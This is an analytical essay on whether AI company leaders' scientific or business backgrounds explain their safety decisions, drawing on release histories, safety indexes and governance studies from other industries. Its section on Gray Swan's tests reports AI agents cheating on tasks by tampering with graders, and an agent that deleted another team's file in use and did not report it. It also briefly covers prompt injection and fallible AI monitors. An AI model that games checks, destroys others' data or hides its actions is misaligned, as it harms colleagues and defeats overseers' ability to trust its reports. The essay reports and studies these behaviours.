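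The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that safety staff can still get a model cancelled under the new arrangement, at least when the evidence is strong and the company has just had a public failure. A harder case would be a model with weak signs of danger, a rival about to launch and a research chief who believes the tests are wrong. OpenAI could protect its safety staff then by letting the head of safety take a disagreement straight to the board, and by requiring the board's consent to dismiss that person. Banks often give their chief risk officers similar protection, whoever runs the bank.

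## Comparing decisions across AI companies

OpenAI's record alone cannot isolate the effect of a leader's background, but comparing several companies might do better.

The table sorts decisions by whether a research leader headed the group responsible and whether the decision was cautious or hasty. A decision counts as cautious if the company delayed or restricted something it could have gone ahead with, and gave safety as a reason. It counts as hasty if the company loosened a safety rule, or released a model before finishing its checks or publishing its safety information.

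| | Cautious | Hasty or looser |
|---|---|---|
| Research leader | Anthropic keeps its first chatbot private (2022), delays Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), restricts Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) and delays a training run (November 2026) | Meta's research group releases and withdraws Galactica (2022); Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety report (2025); Anthropic weakens its promise to pause (2026) |
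| Other leader | Google withholds its LaMDA chatbot (2021–22) | Google launches Bard (2023); xAI releases Grok 4 without a safety report (2025) |

### Anthropic's delays

In February 2025, Dario Amodei received a message that senior safety staff feared a new model could help people make biological weapons. Anthropic was days away from releasing the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. According to a profile of Amodei in Bloomberg Businessweek, the company's testers were at a security conference in Santa Cruz. They took over a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts and tested the model while Amodei joined by video. The testers offered to go without sleep and finish in 72 hours. He replied, "If you do that, you will not do a good job," and told them to take longer.

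After almost a week, the team decided that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it a little late. Amodei called the delay "painful". This is the best-documented case in the table, because it is clear who made the decision and that the people who offered to rush were, surprisingly, the safety testers.

Still, the quotations come from Amodei, and Anthropic's delay was short, at about a week. One complaint about OpenAI's GPT-4o was that its tests for catastrophic risks had taken only about a week. The cases aren't equivalent, since Anthropic spent its week on a single worry, but they show how much people's judgment of a decision can depend on who describes it.

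Anthropic's first delay was much longer. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but did not offer it to the public until March 2023. The company said in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it chose to use the model for safety research first, and began releasing it once the gap with other public models was smaller. The statement attributes the choice to the company as a whole. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". But nobody knew in 2022 how popular chatbots would become, so keeping Claude private probably seemed a smaller sacrifice then than it does now.

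Anthropic had a more specific reason for restricting Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit has experts grade AI companies, reports that the model found thousands of flaws in almost every major operating system and browser that the software's makers did not know about. The model also wrote working attacks without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The company did not name an individual who made the decision, but its policy gives such decisions to Amodei and Jared Kaplan, who are both scientists.

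The US government prompted some of the later restrictions in 2026. When Anthropic released a related model, Fable 5, in June, the Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days on national security grounds. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government then asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while the government assessed the model. Anyone counting restricted releases as evidence of a leader's caution would have to exclude these two.

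*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the last of Anthropic's delays, which Amodei announced in November 2026. The company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quoted his explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

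Others wanted much more. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026), written for the research group AI Futures Project, welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. The delay is therefore cautious by industry standards, though people who think the whole industry should stop would not consider it so.

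All four cautious decisions by research leaders were made at Anthropic, so they may have more to do with the company than with its leaders' scientific backgrounds. Amodei told Businessweek that he and his co-founders left OpenAI because they wanted to operate differently and to work with people they trusted. Founders who set out to be more careful than their old employer will probably delay more models, whatever they studied. Anthropic's co-founders also included a former journalist and a former manager of risk programmes.

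Anthropic's record on military customers is harder to classify. Under Amodei, it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised it for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school that killed many civilians. When journalists asked Amodei about the company's possible role in one such strike, he said he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use had not crossed Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

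### Research leaders in a hurry

In November 2022, Meta's AI research group released a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model it had trained on millions of scientific papers and textbooks to help scientists summarise research and write articles. Users quickly showed that it invented references and produced nonsense in the authoritative style of an encyclopaedia. The team took the demonstration offline after three days but left the model available to researchers.

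Meta never said who had approved Galactica's launch. Mark Zuckerberg ran the company, but Galactica was a research project, and the most senior person to defend it in public was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. He blamed people who had misused the demo. A year later Ross Taylor, the Galactica paper's first author, was more self-critical, saying that a small, overstretched team had put a raw model online without enough checks. Meta was not selling Galactica, so it had little commercial pressure to hurry. ChatGPT appeared two weeks after Galactica and made many of the same mistakes, but the public was far more forgiving.

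Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a company describes a model and its safety tests, although it had promised governments that it would publish such reports for important new models. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available. Google published a short report about three weeks later, and outside experts complained that it left out important details.

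Google did not say who had approved the timing. Demis Hassabis headed the division responsible, and its technology chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, announced the model, so research leaders held the two most relevant posts. If Google's account is right, the company tested the model in time and its only failure was publishing the report late, but outsiders could not tell this until the report came out.

Anthropic's changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy are the hardest case to reconcile with the expectation that scientists will be stricter. In the earlier policy, the company promised to stop training or releasing more dangerous models if it lacked adequate safeguards. The February 2026 version made much of this promise depend on what competitors were doing. Kaplan told *Time* that stopping training while rivals raced ahead would not have helped anyone. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called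 the change a "walk-back" and urged Anthropic to reverse it.

Kaplan's argument is reasonable if the alternative is that the least careful company leads. But a promise to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company, and this one lasted only until that became likely. It is also easier to identify who is responsible here than in most of the other cases, because changes to the policy start with Amodei and Kaplan and need the board's approval. Nine months later, the company delayed its training run though no rule required it to, so the looser rule did not prevent a cautious decision.

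Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause. Scientists lead two of these companies and business leaders lead the other two.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google presented LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation, in 2021 but did not let the public use it as a chatbot. Two of the researchers behind it, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pressed for a release. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that executives had refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Sundar Pichai, a product leader, asked the two to stay, but they left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, a chatbot company.

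Google's caution about releasing LaMDA reverses the usual story, in which researchers urge caution and product leaders want to move faster. Google's safety reasons were probably sincere, since LaMDA could produce false and offensive answers. But Google also had a very profitable search engine to protect, and a product leader with a successful product can have a strong commercial reason to wait. In December 2022, Pichai and Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, explained the company's caution to staff. Dean said that mistakes would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's.

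That reason soon mattered much less. After ChatGPT became popular, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to users the following month. Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, the model Google had been holding back. Bloomberg later reported that some employees who tested Bard had begged the company not to launch it, and one had called it "a pathological liar". Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority.

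LaMDA and Bard are the closest thing in the table to an experiment, because the company, Pichai's background and roughly the technology were the same in both years. By the second year, a competitor had arrived and shown that the public would tolerate a chatbot that made mistakes.

### Grok 4 at xAI

In July 2025, the version of xAI's chatbot Grok that answers users on the social network X praised Hitler in a series of posts. xAI apologised and blamed a change to the bot's instructions, which had made it imitate extremist posts for about 16 hours. It said the underlying language model was not at fault. Elon Musk, a business leader, presented the company's new model, Grok 4, the day after the posts appeared.

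xAI published no safety report with Grok 4. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this in public, and one of them, Samuel Marks of Anthropic, called it reckless. They worked for rivals, but had also criticised a practice that is easy to check. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. It released a model card about six weeks after the launch.

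Musk announced the release and controlled the company, so he was probably responsible for the timing, although xAI's safety framework does not specify who approves a model. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in 2026 that xAI still had no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to decisions about release, so they thought the thresholds had no real effect.

xAI and Google therefore made similar mistakes within four months of each other. Both released a leading model first and published the safety report later, and both said that they had done the tests. xAI's delay was longer, and its decision looks worse because its chatbot had failed so badly the day before. But the difference between the business leader and the scientist here is one of degree.

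Each of the four cells contains at least one case, so a research background neither guarantees caution nor is necessary for it. The cases cannot show how often each kind of leader is hasty, because they were chosen for being well known and for fitting a cell. A company that publishes a complete report on time gets little attention. Estimating a rate would require judging every release, preferably without knowing which company made it. Comparisons that measure all the companies the same way avoid part of this selection problem.

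### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security and safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results, on 1 December 2026. One test in the tracker measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and the score is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated.

Cheating here means using a shortcut to earn a good score without doing the job properly. For example, an agent might tamper with the program that grades its work, or reach the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, described an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a file of about nine gigabytes that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

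| Model | Company | Label of the company's or division's head | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Business | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Business | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Research | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Research | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | Research | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Research | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | Research | 18.6% |
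| Grok 4.7 | xAI | Business | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | Research | 62.8% |

The best model comes from a company with a business leader, and the worst comes from a division run by a scientist. But Grok 4.7, which is close to the bottom, also comes from a company with a business leader. Moonshot, also run by a scientist, was among the makers of open-weight models that did badly, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

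Differences within a company can be larger than differences between companies. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Hassabis was in charge of all of them. Anthropic cut its rate from 14.1% to 4.1% between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 under the same chief executive. The leader's background cannot explain most of this variation. Newer models and better training methods are more likely explanations.

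The exact order near the top is also uncertain. Faisal reported that the true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order changes with the test. Some agents are easy to trick with instructions hidden in a web page or document, an attack called indirect prompt injection, but Google's newest models were among the most resistant to it.

Testers even have to choose what counts as cheating. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly forbid. It uses another AI model to read everything the agent thought and did, and it treats its counts as minimum estimates because this monitor can miss cases. An agent that destroys a colleague's file without breaking an explicit rule might count as cheating in one test but not in another.

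Gray Swan also has a possible conflict of interest. Its co-founder Zico Kolter chairs the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, has a written policy on conflicts of interest and publishes results for each model, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. It keeps its questions secret so that companies cannot train on them, which is sensible but makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the scenarios suit one company's models. Nothing suggests that Gray Swan favoured OpenAI, though a repeat of the tests by people with no ties to any developer would be more convincing.

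A cheating rate describes a model's behaviour, which depends on many choices by the people who trained it. Gray Swan tests models when they come out, so a leader deciding on a release would not have had its results. The results also don't show whether that leader ignored a warning or never received one. Even a leader who knew the rate might reasonably release a model that cheats often if it is meant only for harmless tasks, and hold back one that cheats rarely if it can attack power stations.

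### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute assesses companies rather than models in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies from published documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. The indicators cover six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping very powerful AI under control), governance and information sharing.

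Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A (4 points) to F (0 points). Each expert graded only the areas within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

| Company | Label of its head | Score | Grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Research | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
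| OpenAI | Business | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Research | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | Business | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | Not coded | 0.88 | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not coded | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | Business | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | Business | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | Research | 0.33 | F | No |

Scientists run the companies in first, third and last place. Mistral fits least well with the view that scientists are more careful. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, is a former DeepMind researcher, but the reviewers wrote that its leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI and sometimes dismiss them. A scientist can understand the technology and still conclude that others exaggerate its dangers.

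The index reflects a leader's choices more directly than the cheating test does. One indicator covers whether leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, and others cover the company's structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. But public statements are a poor guide to decisions. The Future of Life Institute itself found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match how their companies did business or lobbied on new laws.

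The institute also acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and must assume that official reports are true. It cannot assess how well companies guard their models' weights, for example, because they rarely disclose this, and it may undervalue a good safety culture because culture is hard to observe. A company with careful leaders and few publications would therefore get a low grade. One indicator also reflects the institute's own views. It records whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met.

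The reviewers could judge whether a leader had the power to ignore safety staff, but not how often the leader used it. They wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and they could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

This edition uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, so it leaves out the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's cancelled model and Anthropic's training delay. The next edition could therefore look quite different even if no company changes its leader.

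### How little seven companies can show

This comparison classifies the heads of seven of the nine companies in the index by background. Three are research leaders, and their companies average 1.67 points, compared with 1.18 for the other four. Taken alone, these averages could support an argument that scientists run safer companies.

The difference could easily be chance. There are 35 ways to choose three companies out of seven:

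7! ÷ (3! × 4!) = 35

If background had no connection with the scores, each of these 35 groups of three would be equally likely to be the one led by scientists. In 10 of them, the average score is at least as high as that of the actual research-led companies, so a gap at least this large in favour of scientists would appear by chance 29% of the time.

With only seven companies, even the strongest possible result would be weak evidence. If the three research-led companies had taken the top three places, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 35, or about 3%. But those companies taking the bottom three places would have attracted just as much attention. Counting both outcomes, as a two-sided test does, gives 2 in 35, or nearly 6%, which is above the 5% threshold many researchers use for statistical significance.

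The result also depends heavily on individual companies. Without Mistral, the research group's average would rise from 1.67 to 2.34. If Pichai rather than Hassabis counts as Google's leader, only Anthropic and Mistral remain in the research group. They average 1.50, compared with 1.35 for the other five, so most of the gap disappears.

The choice of measure adds another problem. Gray Swan has 17 tests and the index has 37 indicators, which makes 54 possible ways to compare companies. Suppose that someone could rank the seven companies on all of them, that the measures were unrelated, and that background made no difference. The chance that at least one measure would put the three scientists on top is:

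1 − (34/35)⁵⁴ ≈ 79%

Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still be far above 1 in 35. Someone who hoped to show that business leaders are safer could also get the result they wanted by choosing the cheating test, comparing OpenAI with Google and ignoring xAI. The best protection is to choose the measure and decide how to classify each leader before looking at the results.

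The five companies in the index that answered the institute's survey took the top five places, and the four that did not took the bottom four. The probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 126. Answering the survey predicts a company's place in the index much better than being run by a scientist does. The link is partly mechanical, because answering is itself an indicator and gives the reviewers more evidence. Companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer questions about it.

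## Pay, competition and company rules as other explanations

AI companies differ a lot in how carefully they release models, but their leaders' backgrounds explain little of the difference. What leaders stand to gain, how close their rivals are and who can overrule them may all explain more. One way to tell these explanations apart is to imagine a scientist replacing a business leader at one company while nothing else changes.

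| If this matters most | Release decisions after the swap | What would change them instead |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Become more cautious | A leader with another kind of career |
| Pay and ownership | Stay the same, if the scientist gets the same shares and bonuses | A different pay package |
| Competition | Stay the same, as long as rivals are equally close | A rival falling behind, or an agreement to slow down |
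| Company rules | Stay the same, if the same people can block a release | A new veto or reporting line |

Nobody has run this experiment at an AI company, but researchers have studied pay, market pressure and internal controls in other industries.

### Stock options and product recalls

Boards often pay chief executives partly in stock options, which are rights to buy the company's shares later at a fixed price. Suppose the fixed price is $100, today's share price. If the share price rises to $150, the option is worth $50. If it falls to $20, the holder doesn't buy and loses nothing. A project with an even chance of either result would cost an ordinary shareholder $15 a share on average (½ × $50 − ½ × $80), but it would be worth an average of $25 per option to the option holder. Boards create this imbalance on purpose, because chief executives have jobs and reputations to lose and might otherwise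 avoid risks.

Three management scholars, Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak, suspected that options might also lead to unsafe products, as Gilroy (2015) described in *Throwing caution to the wind*. They studied companies in two industries that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates closely. According to Public Citizen, they calculated the share of each chief executive's pay that came from options, averaged over two years, and compared it with the company's later recalls.

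Companies that paid more in options were more likely to have a recall, and had more of them. Raising options from 25% to 75% of pay increased the probability of a recall by 35%, according to a press report quoted in *Stock options* (2016), a post on a blog about corporate responsibility. This seems to be a relative increase, which would raise a 10% chance of a recall to 13.5%.

The study can't fully separate pay from strategy. A board that wants bold new products may give its chief executive more options and also approve riskier products. The link was weaker for founders and for chief executives who had been in the job longer, according to NC State's summary of the study. Founders or co-founders run most of the main AI companies, so options may influence these leaders less than they influence a hired manager at a drug company.

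### What AI executives own

The best-documented stakes are at Anthropic, because it had to disclose them before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder held between 232 million and 244 million shares at the end of September 2026, or about 1.4% of the company. The four scientists held an average of 239 million shares each, and the other three founders (an engineer, a former journalist and a former manager of risk programmes) averaged 243 million.

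These seven people therefore have different backgrounds but nearly the same financial interest in the company. If the scientists among them were more cautious about releases, ownership could not explain the difference. But outsiders don't know how the founders disagree, and the founders also have different jobs.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and that the first-day closing price of $97.17 made each founder's stake worth over $20 billion. The founders have promised to give most of this money away, which makes greed a less likely motive, but the size of their gifts still depends on the share price.

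Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average exercise price of $2.91. The lopsided incentive in the recall study hardly applies to options with such a low exercise price. If the share price fell from $97 to $50, someone with an option at $2.91 would lose $47, the same as someone who owned a share. Anthropic's staff therefore have a great deal to lose from a scandal, as well as from falling behind OpenAI.

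Sam Altman told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI. If that is still true, he has a much smaller financial stake in his company than Anthropic's scientists have in theirs. Based on pay alone, we would then expect Altman to be more patient than Dario Amodei, the opposite of what critics of business leaders expect. But Altman could still care about power, reputation or his other investments.

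Share ownership is a poor safeguard against the worst outcomes, because shareholders can lose only what they have invested. If an accident would wipe out the company whether it did $2 trillion or $20 trillion of damage, owning shares gives nobody an extra reason to prevent the larger one. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a major AI incident.

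### Earnings targets and injured workers

A company with public shares also faces quarterly profit forecasts from analysts, and its share price can drop if it misses one. In early 2005, eBay's shares fell 22% after it missed a forecast by one cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether managers cut corners on safety to avoid such a fall. They matched US government injury records from 2002 to 2011 with the earnings of 868 companies, producing 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces. They looked for companies that had exactly met or narrowly beaten their earnings forecast. Earlier research had found that these companies were more likely to have strained to reach the target than those that beat it comfortably.

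OHS Insider reported that about one in 24 workers was injured at companies that met or barely beat their forecasts, compared with one in 27 elsewhere. After Caskey and Ozel allowed for other differences, injury rates were still 5% to 15% higher in periods when a company did so. Workloads had risen at these companies, and managers had cut spending they could postpone, which can include maintenance and training. The link was weaker where unions were strong or where injuries quickly raised a company's insurance costs.

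An AI company under similar pressure could shorten its tests or move computing power from safety research to paying customers. Neither change would appear as a cost in the next quarter's results. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman gave safety work as his reason for not taking OpenAI public in 2026, and said an IPO would come at an "ill-advised moment". He may have had a second reason, since *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) had reported in June that he was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion.

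Public markets can also improve safety, because analysts ask questions. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed, especially where internal oversight was weak. Managers at companies with more analyst coverage also talked about safety more often in earnings calls. But injuries are easy to count, and analysts would find it much harder to judge whether an AI company had tested a model for long enough.

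### Why a close rival makes everyone hurry

A rival raises the cost of a delay before it has launched anything. Suppose a month of extra testing costs a company $10 million in sales, plus another $30 million if a rival launches first. If q is the chance that the rival will launch during that month, the expected cost of the delay in millions of dollars is:

C = 10 + 30q

If testing finds 40% of serious flaws and each one does $500 million of harm, as assumed earlier, we can calculate how likely a flaw must be for waiting to be worthwhile.

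| Chance that the rival launches during the month | Expected cost of delay | Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of a flaw is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (both companies have agreed to wait) | $10 million | 5% |
| 20% | $16 million | 8% |
| 50% | $25 million | 12.5% |
| 90% | $37 million | 18.5% |

A leader who puts the chance of a flaw at 10% would wait in the first two cases and release the model in the others, though nothing about the leader has changed. A rumour is enough to raise q, and because the rival is making the same calculation, each company is more likely to rush if the other does. Background could still affect the result if, for example, a former product manager overestimated how much being second would hurt the company.

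Many scientists at AI companies say that they can't escape this pressure. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees in July, described each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. Their request suggests that scientific training alone isn't enough to resist competition.

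In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further and wrote that no company had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier.

Business leaders said much the same within a week. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis all endorsed it within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Two of the four men are scientists and two are businesspeople. One would expect such broad agreement if they faced the same pressures. Agreeing was also easy, because none of them had to slow down that day and Congress was threatening to impose stricter rules.

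Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, separated what one company can do from what needs cooperation. He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. He wrote that some of this would be legally difficult and need government support.
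- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Amodei thought American companies could safely slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones. A leader who accepts this can choose to delay by weeks or months, but not years.

In his second essay, in November, Amodei asked for a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a way to control the pace of the most advanced models. He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

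Amodei also argued that competition can make companies safer, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic asks people who accept its job offers to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He wrote that after a few candidates had done this, the other companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. Good practices could plausibly spread this way, since AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, but the evidence is Amodei's own impression of rival companies.

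In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objected to this theory because Anthropic has more influence when it leads, so it has a reason to race, and this gives others a reason to race too. He had earlier concluded from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company would not slow down on its own, apart from admitting the evaluators. Anthropic's delayed training run shows that this was too pessimistic, but the delay lasted only weeks. Competition seems to affect how long a company will wait more than whether it waits.

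Some critics respond differently to the same incentives, with proposals that do not depend on finding a chief executive with the right career. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf does not want the industry to police itself, however sincere its leaders are. Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown.

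### When profit makes nuclear plants safer

The pursuit of profit does not always make a dangerous technology more dangerous. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman studied nuclear safety after many American states opened their electricity markets to competition. Regulated utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies, which had to sell their electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

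Hausman compared how safety changed at the reactors that were sold with how it changed over the same years at those that were not. Her measures included unplanned events that can lead to an accident, fires, serious violations of safety rules and workers' exposure to radiation. Overall, safety improved after the sales, and the reactors also produced more electricity.

The likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. A regulated utility could often pass the cost of a shutdown on to its customers, but an independent owner had to bear it. Much of the maintenance that prevents a shutdown also prevents accidents, so the new owners had a strong financial reason to do it well.

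Something similar happens at AI companies when the fault also makes the product worse, as with OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. But a model that would help a terrorist make a biological weapon can be an excellent product for everyone else, and the company loses no sales until someone misuses it.

The reactors Hausman studied also had government inspectors permanently on site, and none had a catastrophic accident during the study. The results therefore show that profit and safety can go together when supervision is strict and the problems are common. AI companies have much less supervision, and the problems that worry people most are rare.

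### Strong risk officers at banks

Banks offer a test of whether someone inside a company can restrain its leaders. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks had a chief risk officer, but some of these officers had far more influence than others. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli compared just over 70 large American banking groups in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013).

Each bank received a score for the strength and independence of its risk management. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people and earned a lot relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included independent directors with banking experience.

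Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares did better. They also had less tail risk, measured by the average return on a bank's shares during the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Ellul and Yerramilli found a similar link between strong risk management and lower tail risk over the whole period from 1995 to 2010.

Tail risk is a useful measure for this comparison because the main worry about AI is also rare, very bad outcomes. However, cautious directors may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, so the study may overstate the officer's effect.

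Three protections might carry over from banks and other industries to AI companies:

Ellul and Yerramilli measured status, not the formal power to stop a decision, so their results only indirectly support giving a safety officer a veto. Jared Kaplan, who may have such a veto at Anthropic, would probably rank high in status, since he owns slightly more shares than Amodei. But those shares, worth over $20 billion, also give him a reason to want a successful launch. A bank's risk officer paid mostly in shares would have the same conflict of interest. A better arrangement might combine high rank with a salary that doesn't depend on the share price.

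Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, found that banks did better during the crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive. They measured profits and share returns, so this is not direct evidence about safety. The idea should still carry over easily to AI companies, because executives cannot block a warning about their own decisions if it goes straight to the board. The directors would need to know enough about AI to act on such a warning.

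How well an outside audit works probably depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, that normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Amodei compared the evaluators inside Anthropic to the government supervisors placed inside banks, but Anthropic invited its evaluators, while banks cannot choose their supervisors.

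None of these protections requires the chief executive to be a scientist. They may matter more under a scientist, because colleagues could be slower to question someone known for understanding the technology well.

### New leaders announce more recalls

How long a leader has been in the post can also affect safety decisions. *CEO Tenure and Recall Risk Management in the Consumer Products Industry* (Mayo, Ball and Mills, 2022) found that companies announced more recalls when their chief executive was new. A new chief executive can blame a predecessor for the faulty product, while one who has been in charge for ten years probably approved it and would be admitting their own mistake by recalling it.

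A new leader of an AI company might report more safety problems than the previous one, whether a scientist replaces a business leader or a salesperson replaces a scientist. In the first case, people would naturally credit the scientist's training, but the cause could be that the leader is new. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to study changes in both directions. Reports should rise after both kinds of change if newness is the cause, but if background is the cause, they should rise when scientists arrive and fall when they leave.

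OpenAI became more cautious after Greg Brockman took over its products, but his being new to the role may explain little of the change. He had been one of the company's leaders since it began, so he could hardly blame the previous management. At companies whose founders stay for many years, leaders can't distance themselves from old mistakes, which may make those mistakes harder to admit.

### Owners choose both the leader and the incentives

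Background and incentives often work together because the same people choose both. A board that wants an AI company to grow quickly before it goes public might appoint someone who has launched several popular products, pay that person mostly in options and let them overrule the head of safety. If the company then releases a dangerous model, the leader's background, pay and powers could all have contributed, but the board would have chosen all three because it wanted growth.

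Replacing this leader with a scientist might change safety decisions very little. The board could offer the scientist the same stock options and dismiss the scientist after a few disappointing quarters. Scientists who worried most about safety might also refuse the job on those terms, so the board might hire one whose attitude to safety was similar to the previous leader's.

Owners who want caution can use the same method. Anthropic's founders wanted a company that took safety seriously, so they used the trust and their own votes to limit investors' power over it. Any caution at Anthropic may therefore come from its founders' aims, reinforced by their scientific careers, the company's rules and its choice of staff.

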